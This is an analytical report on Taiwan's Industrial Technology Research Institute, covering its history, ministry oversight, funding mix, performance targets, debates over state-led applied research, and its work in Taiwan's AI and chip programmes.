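# ITRI's place in Taiwan's national AI strategy and industrial policy

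## What ITRI is, who governs it and who pays for it

The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI, 工研院) is a non-profit applied-research institute near Hsinchu in northern Taiwan. In 2025 it had about 6,700 staff and an income of NT$34 billion (roughly US$1.1 billion). Its engineers develop technology from laboratories at home and abroad until a factory could use it, then pass it to Taiwanese firms through licences, contract research, new companies and pilot lines. Pilot lines are small production lines where firms try out a design or process before mass production. The Ministry of Economic Affairs supervises ITRI, and the government supplies most of its money.

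ITRI also works under two national programmes. The AI Taiwan Action Plan is the cabinet's AI plan, with a first phase from 2018 to 2021 and a second from 2023 to 2026. The Taiwan Chip-based Industrial Innovation Program (the chip programme) is a plan to spend NT$300 billion between 2024 and 2033 on chip technology and its use in other industries.

### Founding and the chip companies

The government founded ITRI in 1973 to move Taiwan's economy, which still relied largely on low-cost, labour-intensive manufacturing, into higher technology. The economy minister, Sun Yun-suan, merged three of his ministry's research centres, for chemicals, metals and mining, and moved them to Hsinchu with about 400 employees. According to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, an American study that draws on interviews in Taiwan in 2012, Sun worked out his technology strategy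 with Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the US electronics company RCA. They chose semiconductors, concluded that Taiwan would have to acquire the technology from the United States, and counted on ethnic Chinese engineers in American companies to help absorb it.

ITRI opened an electronics centre in 1974 and signed a technology-transfer agreement with RCA in 1976. RCA trained the first group of engineers, and ITRI then built Taiwan's first plant for three-inch wafers and trained more people there. It later moved staff and technology into new companies, spinning off United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) in 1981 and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), now the world's largest contract chipmaker, in 1987. TSMC was led by Morris Chang, a Texas Instruments veteran whom the government had recruited to run ITRI. The Dutch company Philips contributed US$58 million and its production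 technology for a 27.6% stake in TSMC. By early 2012 ITRI had formally spun off 162 companies. Few resemble TSMC, and the National Academies put the success rate of spin-offs financed by ITRI's own venture-capital arm at about three in ten.

### A foundation under a ministry

Legally, ITRI is a foundation (財團法人), a legal person built on an endowment, with no shareholders. Because the state provided the endowment, the Ministry of Economic Affairs (經濟部) is responsible for ITRI and appraises it each year together with 21 other government-endowed foundations. In its appraisal for 2025, the ministry gives ITRI's purpose as providing industry with research services to speed up the development of industrial technology. ITRI's permitted activities also include investing in related businesses and, where government policy or industrial upgrading calls for it, manufacturing, trial production and trial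 operation.

ITRI's board approves the work plan, the budget and, after the year ends, the accounts. ITRI sends these to the ministry, which forwards them to the Executive Yuan (Taiwan's cabinet) and the Legislative Yuan (its parliament) for review. Legislators sometimes change the figures. In the 2013 budget, they left income unchanged at NT$18.95 billion but cut NT$199.7 million of bonuses above the civil-service standard, according to the review the Office of the President (總統府) published that June. They also complained that the top posts at such foundations often went to retiring officials, and demanded that government appointees be no older than 62 when they first take office.

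The ministry also oversees ITRI between budgets. ITRI's staff are not civil servants, but the ministry approves their pay scale and bonus rules, along with ITRI's internal organisation and its accounting and audit systems. A change of director needs permission from the ministry, which also receives the minutes of every board meeting within a month.

### The board

The charter provides for 11 to 15 directors. The present board, whose term runs from July 2024 to July 2027, has 15, and the ministry lists them all as government appointees. As of 30 April 2026, three were ministers: the ministers of economic affairs and digital affairs, and the head of the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy and leads the chip programme. Four were university presidents, one chaired the foundation that accredits universities, six headed companies, and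 the other was ITRI's chairman.

The government appointees therefore include people who are not officials. Three of the six company heads run private manufacturers: Wistron (computers and servers), Qisda (electronics) and Sino-American Silicon Products (wafers). The others run the state oil company CPC and two firms in which the state is a large shareholder, Chunghwa Telecom and the aircraft maker AIDC. Neither TSMC nor UMC has a seat. Industry is well represented, but by people the government picked. The seats seem to belong to offices more than to individuals. In the year to April 2026, the economy minister, the digital minister and the chairman of AIDC all changed, and each successor took over the seat at ITRI.

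The government also appointed all three supervisors who oversee the board. One is a deputy head of the cabinet's budget and accounting office, one chairs the state power company Taipower, and one is an accounting professor. One of the 18 directors and supervisors is a woman, and the ministry notes that ITRI misses its gender target.

ITRI's chairman, Wu Tsung-tsong, headed the science council in 2023. He explained the chip programme to the press when the council presented it to the cabinet, as the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce reported in *Taiwan's $30 Billion "Chip-Driven Industrial Innovation Program"* (2023). Wu Cheng-wen, who succeeded him at the council, now sits on ITRI's board. This must make coordination easier, but it also means that some of the people who planned the programme now govern an institute that carries it out, and they have little reason to ask whether another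 body would do the job better. ITRI's president, Chang Pei-zen, manages the institute day to day.

### Where the money comes from

ITRI took in NT$33.97 billion in 2025, and 70.0% of it came from government. The table shows the amount from each source in billions of NT dollars and its share of the year's income. The 2024 figures come from the ministry's appraisal for that year, and the 2023 figures are calculated from the year-on-year changes it reports.

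| Source of income | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government subsidies | 11.34 (42.6%) | 15.31 (48.7%) | 15.68 (46.2%) |
| Government commissions | 7.31 (27.4%) | 7.95 (25.2%) | 8.10 (23.8%) |
| All government | 18.66 (70.0%) | 23.26 (73.9%) | 23.79 (70.0%) |
| Private sources | 7.80 (29.3%) | 7.96 (25.3%) | 9.45 (27.8%) |
| Non-operating income | 0.19 (0.7%) | 0.24 (0.8%) | 0.74 (2.2%) |
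| Total | 26.65 | 31.45 | 33.97 |

The state's share of ITRI's income rose by four points in 2024 and fell back in 2025. Total income grew by more than a quarter over those two years, and subsidies account for NT$4.34 billion of the NT$7.32 billion increase. Nearly all of the extra subsidy came in 2024, when subsidies rose by 35%. The chip programme began that year, and the ministry attributes ITRI's 266 extra staff in 2024 partly to government projects in AI and semiconductors. It does not link the extra subsidy to either national programme, so the timing is only suggestive. ITRI's income from government still grew by 2.3% in 2025, but the state's share fell because private income grew by 18.8%.

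The ministry's 27.8% private share includes income that ITRI derives from government projects and from technology transfer, so part of it is what firms pay for technology developed with public money. Selling such technology is sensible for an applied-research institute, but the 27.8% does not measure how much of ITRI could continue operating without state funding.

Government's share of ITRI's funding seems to have grown over a longer period. Around 2012, according to the National Academies, ITRI had 5,728 staff and a budget of about US$600 million a year, half from government and half from the private sector. That split is a round number, and the National Academies may have defined public and private funding differently from the ministry. Even so, these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

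ITRI also made a surplus of NT$2.61 billion in 2025, far more than the NT$120 million it had budgeted. The ministry attributes this mainly to service income and gains on ITRI's shareholdings. The surplus for 2024 was NT$739 million. ITRI's income rose by NT$2.52 billion in 2025, but its spending, calculated as income less surplus, rose by only about NT$0.65 billion. Its net worth at the end of 2025 was NT$18.08 billion.

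ITRI spent some of the money on staff, whose number rose by 177 to 6,703. The ministry attributes the increase to government projects and early hiring in robotics, unmanned systems and AI. Two-thirds of the staff have a master's degree as their highest qualification and 19% have a doctorate, though the number with doctorates fell from 1,272 to 1,249 over the same period.

### Subsidies, commissions and the Technology Development Program

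The ministry lists subsidies (補助) and commissions (委辦) separately in its accounts but defines neither. In ordinary usage, a commission is work that an agency specifies and pays ITRI to do. Agencies often put such work out to tender. The China Productivity Center, another foundation in the 2025 appraisal, gets about 97% of its government revenue from commissions it won through open tenders under the procurement law. A subsidy helps cover the cost of research that ITRI proposes and runs itself, within aims the agency has approved. If the ministry uses the terms this way, the growth in subsidies since 2023 has given ITRI more room to choose its own research and left its funders with fewer fixed requirements to check the results against.

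The economic ministry's main funding channel is the Technology Development Program, which its Department of Industrial Technology manages. The program pays institutes, firms and universities to develop industrial technology. ITRI has worked by contract since its early years. Ding-Yuan Yang, a former ITRI official whom the National Academies cite, recalled that Sun would listen to experts at conferences, and the ministry would then write up minutes and pass "suggestions" to ITRI. ITRI replied with proposals for contracts, which then ran for four years and gave the work some continuity.

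ITRI (工研院) passes some of the programme's money on to universities through small, short subcontracts. In a 2026 call for university partners, its mechanical and mechatronics laboratories invited applications for subcontracts of up to NT$2 million each. They warned applicants that the year's projects would go ahead only once ITRI had signed its contract with the ministry, and that the number of projects and their budgets might change. The laboratories scheduled final interviews for mid-May and set 30 November as the end date, which leaves about half a year for the research.

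The economic ministry contributed at most NT$23.79 billion to ITRI in 2025. That figure, the 70% government share, covers every agency that paid ITRI, so the ministry's own contribution is lower by whatever the science council, the digital ministry and other agencies paid. The ministry's appraisal gives no split by agency. The subsidy line is not a reliable measure of Technology Development Program funding either. A notice that Southern Taiwan University of Science and Technology (STUST) circulated in January 2026 describes the programme's projects at ITRI's materials and chemical laboratories as "commissioned or subsidized" by the ministry, which suggests that the programme's money is split between the commission and subsidy lines.

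### How the ministry grades ITRI

The ministry appraises ITRI every year. The Department of Industrial Technology writes most of the appraisal, commenting on ITRI's dependence on public money, use of property, staffing, fit with national policy and targets. The personnel, accounting, commerce and ethics offices add remarks. The department then chooses one of three outcomes for a foundation: it continues as it is, it comes under closer supervision and has to change, or it closes because it has finished its task or cannot recover. ITRI was allowed to continue for both 2024 and 2025. For 2025, however, the ethics office noted that someone had filed a complaint concerning ITRI, that it had passed the matter to the responsible unit, and that ITRI should improve its internal controls. The arrangement has an obvious weakness, since the department that writes most of the appraisal also runs the programme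 that funds ITRI's research.

In the numerical part, the foundation scores itself. For each target, it divides its result by the target, caps the answer at 100% and multiplies it by the target's weight. It then adds up the scores. A total of 90 or more counts as "good", 80 to 90 as "fair", and anything lower as "needs improvement". ITRI met or beat all five of its targets in 2025 and rated itself "good" on each.

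| Measure | 2024 result | 2025 target | 2025 result | 2026 target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patents transferred to firms | 679 | 600 | 702 | 600 |
| "High-quality patent" cases | 34 | 22 | 30 | 24 |
| Major breakthroughs and industrial contributions | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Income from research results (NT$ million) | 1,586 | 1,172 | 1,632 | 1,208 |
| Income from enterprises (NT$ billion) | 8.80 | 8.40 | 8.92 | 8.70 |

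Four of ITRI's five targets for 2026 are below its 2025 results, and the fifth equals its 2025 result. ITRI could transfer 102 fewer patents in 2026 than in 2025, collect NT$424 million less from its research results, and still earn full marks on both. Every 2025 target was also at or below the 2024 result. The patent target fell from 623 in 2024 to 600 in 2025, even though ITRI transferred 679 patents in 2024.

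The ministry's form advises foundations to aim for growth of 3% or more in their self-earned income. ITRI's two income targets for 2026 are 3.1% and 3.6% above its 2025 targets, but both are below its 2025 results. Because ITRI calculates growth from the old target, exceeding it does not raise the next year's target.

There is a fair defence of the modest target for licence income. ITRI says it keeps this income at a reasonable level because of what small and medium-sized firms can afford. An institute under pressure to maximise its fees would serve the companies that can pay most, which is not why the state set it up. This defence applies less to the patent target and not at all to the target for "breakthroughs". ITRI promised 15 breakthroughs in both years and delivered exactly 15 each time. The category is so broad that ITRI can presumably find 15 cases in any year. Its examples for 2025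 include low-power AI chip technology, satellite ground equipment that it developed with six companies, and an AI system for inspecting poultry houses.

All five measures count output or income, and none captures additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the public money. A firm that licensed one of the 702 patents might otherwise have bought similar technology abroad or developed it in-house, but ITRI would still count the transfer.

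## The main views on state-led applied research

There are roughly three views on whether Taiwan still needs an institute like ITRI. The economic ministry and ITRI argue that firms, especially small ones, will not pay for early and risky research, so a public body has to do it. Taiwan's auditors and many of its legislators accept that argument but doubt that anyone properly checks what the public gets for its money. Other critics think ITRI's method suited a poorer Taiwan that was catching up in hardware, but that the institute has not kept up with the growth of Taiwan's big companies and the shift to software.

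### The case for a public institute

The ministry has paid for early research through the Technology Development Program since 1979. A small firm that paid for such research alone might get nothing back or see competitors copy the result.

The Control Yuan (監察院), the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates the other branches, recorded ITRI's own case for state-led applied research in its *調查報告* (investigation report) of January 2019. ITRI's representative pointed to Fraunhofer, Germany's applied-research organisation, which gets a third of its money from industry, a third from competitions for other German and EU funds, and a third from a government subsidy that needs no review. Fraunhofer spends the subsidy on long-range research. One of its planning heads had warned that if it relied on industry income alone, its research would become increasingly short-term. The ITRI representative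 described this with a stock-market phrase, 短多長空 (bullish in the short run, bearish in the long run).

ITRI thought the decline had already begun. It told the Control Yuan that subsidised government research had fallen from 53% of its income in 2017 to 48% in 2018, and that the harm to Taiwanese industry would be obvious in three or four years. If the ministry's current figure for subsidies measures the same thing, the share had fallen to 42.6% by 2023, the year before the chip programme began. Taiwan's economy still grew quickly in 2021, largely because of demand for electronics. Any damage must have been in products that nobody developed, as the argument implies, but this is hard to check.

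The best-known outside argument for ITRI comes from the National Academies, which call it a "technology intermediary" and give examples of how firms have benefited from it. In 2006, ITRI licensed a transparent-electrode technology to nine Taiwanese LED makers, on terms meant to reduce what they paid for foreign licences. In 2003, it brought 12 companies together to share chip-design components because many were designing the same things separately.

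Flexible displays are a fuller example. Kodak had worked out how to make them on a continuous roll, but gave up on selling them and looked for a competent buyer for the technology. ITRI sent a team to Kodak's laboratories in Rochester, brought the know-how and equipment back to Taiwan, and developed the process further. It worked with materials suppliers, equipment makers and screen manufacturers, so that suppliers would be ready when a firm wanted to start production. The director of ITRI's display centre called this "the secret" of launching an industry. Flexible screens became a big business, though South Korean and Chinese firms now make most of them.

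The National Academies were looking for lessons for American manufacturing policy, and they relied heavily on interviews with ITRI's own managers. That probably made their account more favorable to ITRI. But they included failures, and they also reported that companies had been asking the ministry to give ITRI more money.

Companies that took part in the Technology Development Program also praised it to the Control Yuan. Fair Friend, a machine-tool group, said Taiwanese industry would find it hard to upgrade without government help. Hiwin, which makes precision parts for machinery, said the money mattered less than the chance to bring partners together. Both had received subsidies for their own projects, so their praise is unsurprising. Neither is the kind of small firm the ministry's argument describes. Hiwin, for example, was the world's second-largest maker of linear-motion components.

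### The case for better supervision

The Control Yuan opened its inquiry because the National Audit Office had found weak performance at some research institutes, a low commercialisation rate for products that companies developed with subsidies, and lax approval and checking of projects. Its investigator, 陳小紅, visited ITRI, two smaller institutes, seven companies and a university.

ITRI was the only one of 18 institutes to get the ministry's top grade in all three years from 2014 to 2016. It was also the largest recipient, accounting for NT$8.83 billion of the NT$13.61 billion that institutes spent under the programme in 2017. The next largest, the Institute for Information Industry, spent NT$1.23 billion. The smaller Metal Industries Research and Development Centre complained that it could not compete with institutes of that size for money under the government's "5+2" plan. The plan, a list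 of priority industries, took up about 60% of the ministry's technology budget.

The Control Yuan was more worried about how little ITRI could decide for itself. The ministry officially planned every institute project from the top down, but it let institutes choose their own topics for exploratory research and research facilities, arguing that they understood industry trends better than officials did. These two categories made up only about a tenth of projects. ITRI said that its shrinking exploratory budget left less room for medium- and long-term plans of its own.

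After an inquiry that began with complaints about lax checking, the Control Yuan warned that frequent outside checks, such as quarterly ones, could burden participants and suit fast-moving technology badly. One of the smaller institutes, the Precision Machinery Research and Development Centre, listed its yearly requirements: an outline plan, a detailed plan, a contract, quarterly reports, mid-term and final inspections, a performance review, several surveys, and visits from the audit office. Complaints of too little checking and too much can both be right, because an agency can check paperwork constantly and still not know whether anyone bought the product.

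Fair Friend, for example, said the ministry set the technical bar for its subsidies so high that the company could finish a project with ITRI's help and then be unable to mass-produce the result. The ministry replied that the scheme was for risky research with a market three to five years away, and that reviewers did consider market potential. It said commercial results usually appeared two or three years after a project ended, and that it surveyed companies for five years to catch them. The Control Yuan doubted that the ministry had enough staff to run these surveys and asked whether five years was too long.

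The inquiry was more critical of ITRI's regional sites. ITRI ran innovation parks in central and southern Taiwan, which the ministry had set up to spread research beyond Hsinchu. The southern park made a surplus of NT$184,000 in 2015 and NT$26,000 in each of the next two years, on revenue of about NT$50 million a year. The central park made no surplus. The ministry graded the projects at each park but never the parks themselves, because it considered their purpose to be bringing in researchers. The Control Yuan asked whether politics had counted for more than professional judgement when the government set up such sites.

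It sent its finding on falling research budgets to the cabinet and its other nine findings to the ministry, and asked both to make improvements. The ministry had already acted on some points. In September 2018, for example, it relaxed a rule that limited each company head to three subsidised projects.

Legislators had been harsher in the review of ten foundations' 2010 budgets that the Office of the President (總統府) published in May 2010. They complained that ITRI, whose budget was larger than some ministries', explained whole categories of spending in a few words. It had given no travel plan for the year, although its staff had spent NT$260 million on foreign trips in 2008. They also called ITRI a "free training ground" for the high-tech industry, because new companies paid it modest licence fees and then hired away the teams that had developed the technology. ITRI's supporters count the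 same departures as a success. The National Academies list the movement of staff into companies among the ways that ITRI spreads technology, and TSMC and UMC got started this way.

In the 2013 review, which the Office of the President published, legislators cut bonuses, objected to retired officials in top posts, and told the ministry to replace the head of any foundation that failed two years in a row to increase its private income by 3%. The ministry's current appraisal form still includes the 3% increase, but as a recommendation.

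Legislators had a stronger point about patents. ITRI kept winning more of them but put only 1,400 to 1,800 to use each year, so the share in use fell from 23.8% in 2006 to 17.8% in 2012. Legislators also wanted ITRI to raise the success rate of its exploratory research, since far more exploratory projects from 2001 to 2011 ended without a successor than went on to the next stage of development. This complaint is less convincing because exploratory projects are meant to find out cheaply which ideas fail, and an institute could raise its success rate simply by choosing safer ideas.

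Both reviews demanded that ITRI depend less on the state. Legislators put the government's share of its income at 74% in 2007 and 2008, and at over 70% in 2013. These figures are hard to reconcile with the National Academies' estimate of about half for around 2012, but they are probably more reliable because the legislators were working from ITRI's accounts. The state's share has therefore probably stayed near 70% for most of two decades, rather than rising to that level.

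### Whether Taiwan has outgrown ITRI

The argument that ITRI helps industries that no longer need it predates the AI boom. In 1994 the legislature halved ITRI's budget because critics thought the institute was channelling public money to mature companies, according to the political scientist Douglas Fuller, whom the National Academies cite.

Two later books offer theories to support this argument. Dan Breznitz, in *Innovation and the State* (2007), argued that Taiwan's reliance on public institutes for early research left its firms good at improving and manufacturing what others had invented, and that its software industry did much worse than its hardware industry. Joseph Wong, in *Betting on Biotech* (2011), argued that the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore could pick winners while they were catching up, because the leading countries had already shown what worked. In biotechnology,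 he argued, the same methods achieved little because nobody knew which science would succeed, or when. Taiwan's government made biotechnology a priority in 1982, and thirty years later the National Academies similarly found it unclear whether the modest results justified the investment.

Private research has also grown relative to ITRI's. TSMC spent about NT$204 billion on research and development in 2024, according to its annual report, more than six times ITRI's entire income of NT$31.45 billion that year. Legislators had noticed the trend by 2010, when they pointed out that the electronics manufacturer Hon Hai (Foxconn) had won 1,117 patents in 2007 to ITRI's 539.

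These comparisons show that ITRI can no longer lead Taiwan's largest companies, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can lead smaller ones. TSMC does research for its own factories and has no reason to design electrodes for nine competing diode manufacturers. Patent counts are also a poor guide, because many of ITRI's patents went unused.

Pay may be a more serious problem. ITRI told the Control Yuan that when it was building up the chip industry, its average salary was about 75% of that in the neighbouring science park. By 2018 it was about half, even though the park's average included production workers and nearly everyone at ITRI was a researcher. ITRI can still train people at that pay, but it will struggle to keep the ones it needs to stay ahead of industry.

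The ministry's funding also suits software poorly, because the ministry designed it around laboratories and machines. The security-software company Trend Micro told the inquiry that subsidies covered staff and hardware but not rented cloud computing, which developers increasingly used instead of their own machines. Hiwin added that the rules spread the cost of software over five years, as if it were equipment, although it might be worthless after one. These rules applied to companies' projects, but the same department pays for much of ITRI's research. The department's deputy head answered that for fast-changing technology such as AI, reviewers would usually agree to fix goals for the first six or twelve months and settle the details later. The Precision Machinery centre thought that AI money was going almost entirely to academic research and too little to applying AI in industry.

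The satellite project is the clearest recent case of ITRI reaching its limits. In 2020 the science and economic ministries began a three-year, NT$4 billion programme called Beyond 5G to build Taiwan's first experimental low-Earth-orbit communications satellite, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet. ITRI was to develop the communications payload, the onboard equipment that relays signals. The payload missed its performance benchmarks, and the launch slipped from 2025 to 2027. A Taiwan Space Agency spokesperson said the agency needed 20 times the capacity ITRI could then offer, according to DIGITIMES's *What's delaying Taiwan's LEO communication satellite program?*.

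The science council decided to buy a payload for the first satellite and leave the second satellite's payload to ITRI. The supplier is CesiumAstro, an American company founded in 2017, and the space agency budgeted NT$880 million for the work (Taipei Times, 2025). ITRI then gave up the second payload too. Chuang and Wu reported in *Taiwan shifts to private firms after ITRI exits stalled B5G project* (DIGITIMES, June 2025) that ITRI would end its contract with the space agency after admitting that developing such satellites was outside its expertise. The agency now leads development of the second payload with Taiwanese companies, including the radio-technology firm YTTEK, according to TechNode Global's *YTTEK joins Taiwan’s national B5G LEO satellite program, accelerating indigenous space communications*.

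Before ITRI withdrew, insiders defended it in Chuang and Wu's *Taiwan's B5G satellite program faces setbacks, but experts urge patience*. The insiders said that failure is part of research and that ITRI had taken on a hard problem when it could have picked easy ones to meet its targets. That is fair, since an institute that never failed would be doing the wrong research. But missing the required capacity by a factor of 20 suggests that someone misjudged the task at the start. The case is weaker evidence that Taiwanese companies have outgrown ITRI, because the first replacement came from the United States. The second satellite, due in 2028 under the original schedule, will be a better test of whether they have.

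ITRI has since returned to work closer to its usual role. On 11 November 2026 it opened a laboratory in Hsinchu where manufacturers can test ground antennas against satellites in orbit, as 羅 (2026) reported in *工研院啟用 iMOST Lab衛星通訊測試平台 廠商在境內直接進行衛星連線驗證*. The Department of Industrial Technology supported the laboratory, and the satellite operator SES is ITRI's partner. Firms previously had to send equipment abroad for such tests. Few small antenna makers could afford a facility like this, so it fits the ministry's argument for ITRI much better than the payload did.

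### Where the views part

The deepest disagreement is over additionality, or how much ITRI changed what firms would have done anyway. Without ITRI, the diode makers would presumably have paid more for foreign licences, and the antenna makers would have gone on testing abroad. ITRI saved these firms money and time, which is useful but worth much less than everything they went on to sell. TSMC is the opposite case, since it is hard to see who else in Taiwan would have started it in 1987. To tell such cases apart, the ministry would need to compare firms that got help with similar firms that did not, but the five-year survey it described to the Control Yuan goes only to companies that had completed subsidised projects.

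Supporters and critics also want different things from ITRI's targets. In 2010 legislators wanted ITRI to file more patents, and in 2013 they wanted it to use more of the ones it had. The present target, patents transferred to firms, is an improvement on both. ITRI met all five of its targets in 2025, the year it abandoned the satellite payload. Someone who wants ITRI to take risks might welcome that, because a failed project didn't stop it from meeting its targets. An auditor would conclude that the targets are a poor measure of how risky projects turn out.

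ITRI and legislators differ on how to make the institute more independent. ITRI would like a subsidy it can spend without review, like Fraunhofer's, while legislators want it to rely more on private income. Private income would reduce the ministry's control, but it would also shift research towards customers' immediate needs. Legislators have sometimes tried to direct ITRI's work themselves, asking it in the 2013 review to do more for indigenous crafts and for red quinoa growing in Pingtung, in the far south.

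Party politics seems to matter less than it once did. The National Academies reported that the Democratic Progressive Party tended to see ITRI as a stronghold of its rival, the Kuomintang. Yet the cabinet launched both the AI plan and the chip programme under the Democratic Progressive Party, and gave ITRI work in each.

Whether the method that worked for chips suits AI depends partly on the part of AI involved. In 1976 the government knew what it wanted, RCA was willing to sell it, and engineers could learn the process in a factory and repeat it at home. AI software has no such fixed target. In 2018, when the field moved more slowly, Hiwin told the Control Yuan that a proposal could need changing by the end of a six-month review. But AI also relies on chips, packaging, sensors and factory machinery, which take years to develop and need expensive shared equipment. ITRI's experience is much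 more useful for developing this hardware than for building AI models.

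## ITRI's work under the AI Taiwan Action Plan

The cabinet launched the AI Taiwan Action Plan in January 2018 under Lai Ching-te, then premier and now president. It expected to spend about NT$10 billion a year until 2021, according to CNA's *Premier vows to turn Taiwan into AI technology leader*. The first phase received NT$40 billion in total, the government's AI Taiwan website reported in *Executive Yuan announces artificial intelligence plan*. Robin Bing-Yu Chen, a deputy minister at the science council, lists the plan's five aims in *Human-centered AI*: to develop AI talent, give Taiwan a lead role in AI, make it an AI innovation hub, loosen laws and open test sites, and bring AI into industry.

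### Who did what in the first plan

The ministries of economic affairs, education, and science and technology carried out the plan with the cabinet. Published accounts mostly list tasks by ministry and rarely mention ITRI, so its share of the work has to be inferred from individual projects.

The science ministry, which became the National Science and Technology Council in 2022, oversaw academic research. It worked with companies such as TSMC and Hon Hai on 353 projects and trained 2,482 people with master's or doctoral degrees, according to *AI sets sails, propelling the Ministry of Science and Technology full speed*, from NCHC, the national supercomputing centre. NCHC built the cloud platform that researchers used.

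The economic ministry dealt with industry. Its Department of Industrial Technology and the cabinet's science office planned a grant scheme for start-ups developing AI. The digital ministry took over the scheme in 2023 and opened it to larger companies. Its Administration for Digital Industries (數位發展部數位產業署) reports in *AI領航推動計畫 II 典範案例集* (2025), a collection of case studies, that the scheme has supported just over 30 firms since 2019, including a telecoms operator and a bank that built fraud-detection systems. The grants went to companies, so they gave ITRI no direct role.

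In May 2018 the economic ministry also started a training scheme in which companies supplied problems for trainees to solve. The government wanted about 20 problems from each priority industry and more than 100 working AI solutions, according to AI Taiwan's *AI for Industrial Innovation*. The ministry's industrial bureau reported in AI Taiwan's *MOEA Prepares for the New AI Era* (2018) that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Taiwan AI Academy and the Institute for Information Industry attended the launch. The bureau did not list ITRI among the trainers. The Institute for Information Industry, a separate foundation specialising in software and digital services, later ran the digital ministry's AI talent programme for 2023 and 2024 under contract, according to the title page of *國際AI創新培育模式研究報告* (2024).

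ITRI did run a similar scheme for hardware. In an October 2024 presentation, ITRI's electronics and optoelectronics laboratories invited companies in semiconductors and connected devices to propose projects for students, from third-year undergraduates to doctoral candidates. The students would work on the projects from February to July with supervisors from both ITRI and the company. The economic ministry oversaw the scheme, and companies contributed money, equipment or teaching. A firm could try out a possible recruit for half a year, which would be useful to a small chip designer that cannot compete with TSMC for graduates.

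### From AI on Chip to computing in memory

ITRI had a clearer part in AI chips. In early 2018 the cabinet's science and technology board was preparing a project called AI on Chip to bring together universities, chip designers and manufacturers. The board asked Google, Cisco, MediaTek and several Taiwanese chip companies for advice, according to *Taiwan is Gearing Up for AI Development* (2018), a news item reposted on a hardware forum. The board wanted to develop four types of chip, including one that would combine different kinds of chip in a single package and another that would use new computing architectures.

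The science ministry was already funding university research on memory design, AI chips and new semiconductor materials. It promised to work with the economic ministry towards goals for 2022, according to the Department of Information Services' *Premier praises progress toward Taiwan's rise as AI nation* (2018). This left ITRI its usual role of linking research with manufacturing. In 2019 it helped organise the AI on Chip Taiwan Alliance (AITA), an industry group for companies working on AI chips. In 2025 the digital ministry listed the alliance among the groups through which it would recruit teams for AI competitions.

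Computing in memory is a good example of the new architectures. In an ordinary chip, the processor fetches numbers from memory, multiplies and adds them, and sends the results back. A neural network repeats this for millions of stored values, called weights, and moving them can take more energy than the arithmetic. A computing-in-memory chip does the arithmetic where the weights are stored. In one common design, each memory cell holds a weight and receives an input as a voltage. The current through the cell is proportional to the weight multiplied by the input, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire, so the chip computes a whole sum of products in one step. The result is less exact than digital arithmetic, and converting it to digital form uses some of the energy saved, but the method suits cameras and sensors that run on little power.

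ITRI has worked on this technology with public money and counted the work among its breakthroughs of 2025. It reported in the economic ministry's appraisal for that year that it was helping companies use the technology, but in the published entry it names no company, product or sales figure and gives no measurement of the energy saved. Companies have evidently taken an interest, but seven years after the government started planning AI on Chip, it is much less clear that any of them sells a chip based on ITRI's work.

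### The second plan and the ten AI projects

The cabinet approved the plan's second phase in 2023. This phase kept the emphasis on talent and industry and added a focus on international influence, better conditions for AI development, and AI's effects on society. The cabinet wanted to raise the value of Taiwan's AI industry above NT$250 billion and to use AI to ease labour shortages as the population aged.

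The digital ministry, founded in 2022, took on a large share of the work. Its most detailed plan for getting companies to use AI, *AI產業應用與普及發展計畫* (2025), dates from March 2025 and runs to 2028. The plan divides the work among three agencies. The digital ministry's Administration for Digital Industries handles services and software, the economic ministry's Industrial Development Administration handles factories, and the Department of Industrial Technology develops AI models for particular industries. The plan formally belongs to the chip programme, but it also serves the AI Taiwan Action Plan's aim of spreading AI through industry.

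The third agency's work is the most likely to involve ITRI because the department is ITRI's main research funder, though it also funds other institutes. The department will take TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model built by the science council, or foreign open models, and train them further on an industry's own data. It also plans to work on reducing false answers and making models run faster. The first models, due in 2025, were for marketing videos, the maintenance of circuit-board equipment and images for product inspection. The department aims to test its models in 40 companies and have 1,400 using them by 2028. Its target is eight models, although its notes in the plan list ten.

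There are good reasons to build such models. According to the digital ministry, general models from abroad are often not accurate enough for specialised work, and many manufacturers do not want to send sensitive data to a foreign cloud service. But such models are built on open models that improve every few months, so a department that fixes its list four years ahead may find that a newer general model does the job better. ITRI and its funder would then contribute more by collecting factory data and connecting models to machines than by training models.

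Data is also a problem for TAIDE. The Control Yuan, which questioned officials in December 2024, found that the TAIDE team had been left to gather Chinese-language training text largely on its own. The team had obtained only 58 public-sector datasets, of which only two were available in full on the government's open-data site. Only 2% of government websites had a licence that let the team copy their text freely. The Control Yuan blamed the cabinet and the digital ministry, not the science council or ITRI.

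In 2025 the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency, proposed the Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects, which cover computing power, AI applications and three core technologies: silicon photonics (which moves data with light), quantum computing and robotics. Premier Cho Jung-tai promised NT$100 billion for related projects, according to Taiwan Today's *Premier Cho pledges to continue developing AI in Taiwan* (2025). In *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程*, the science council official 王 (2025) describes the ten projects as extending the second action plan's push to get all kinds of businesses to use AI.

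These accounts do not include ITRI's share of the NT$100 billion, but ITRI already works in at least two of the three core technologies. In 2025 it licensed patents for aligning and inspecting silicon-photonics parts to a company that wanted to enter the equipment market, and it was hiring robotics engineers. This work makes ITRI an obvious candidate for contracts but does not guarantee it a role.

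### Factories, robots and drones

According to the digital ministry's plan, small factories have been slow to adopt AI because many have old machines that cannot export data, or do not know which supplier to trust. Training a camera system to spot faulty parts takes many pictures of faults, which factories with few faults or poor records do not have. The Industrial Development Administration therefore wants system integrators (companies that combine software and equipment for a customer) to use generative AI to make artificial pictures of faults, and then train a cheaper inspection model on them. It plans to help 30 small factories a year this way.

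In 2025 ITRI worked with several large system integrators on using AI to develop programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run production lines. This is sensible work for a public institute, because an improvement made with an integrator can reach many factories that would never hire an AI engineer. ITRI also developed virtual reality safety training for chip plants and a laser-based sensor that uses AI to detect hazards on railways. It has licensed the sensor technology to electronics and computer companies.

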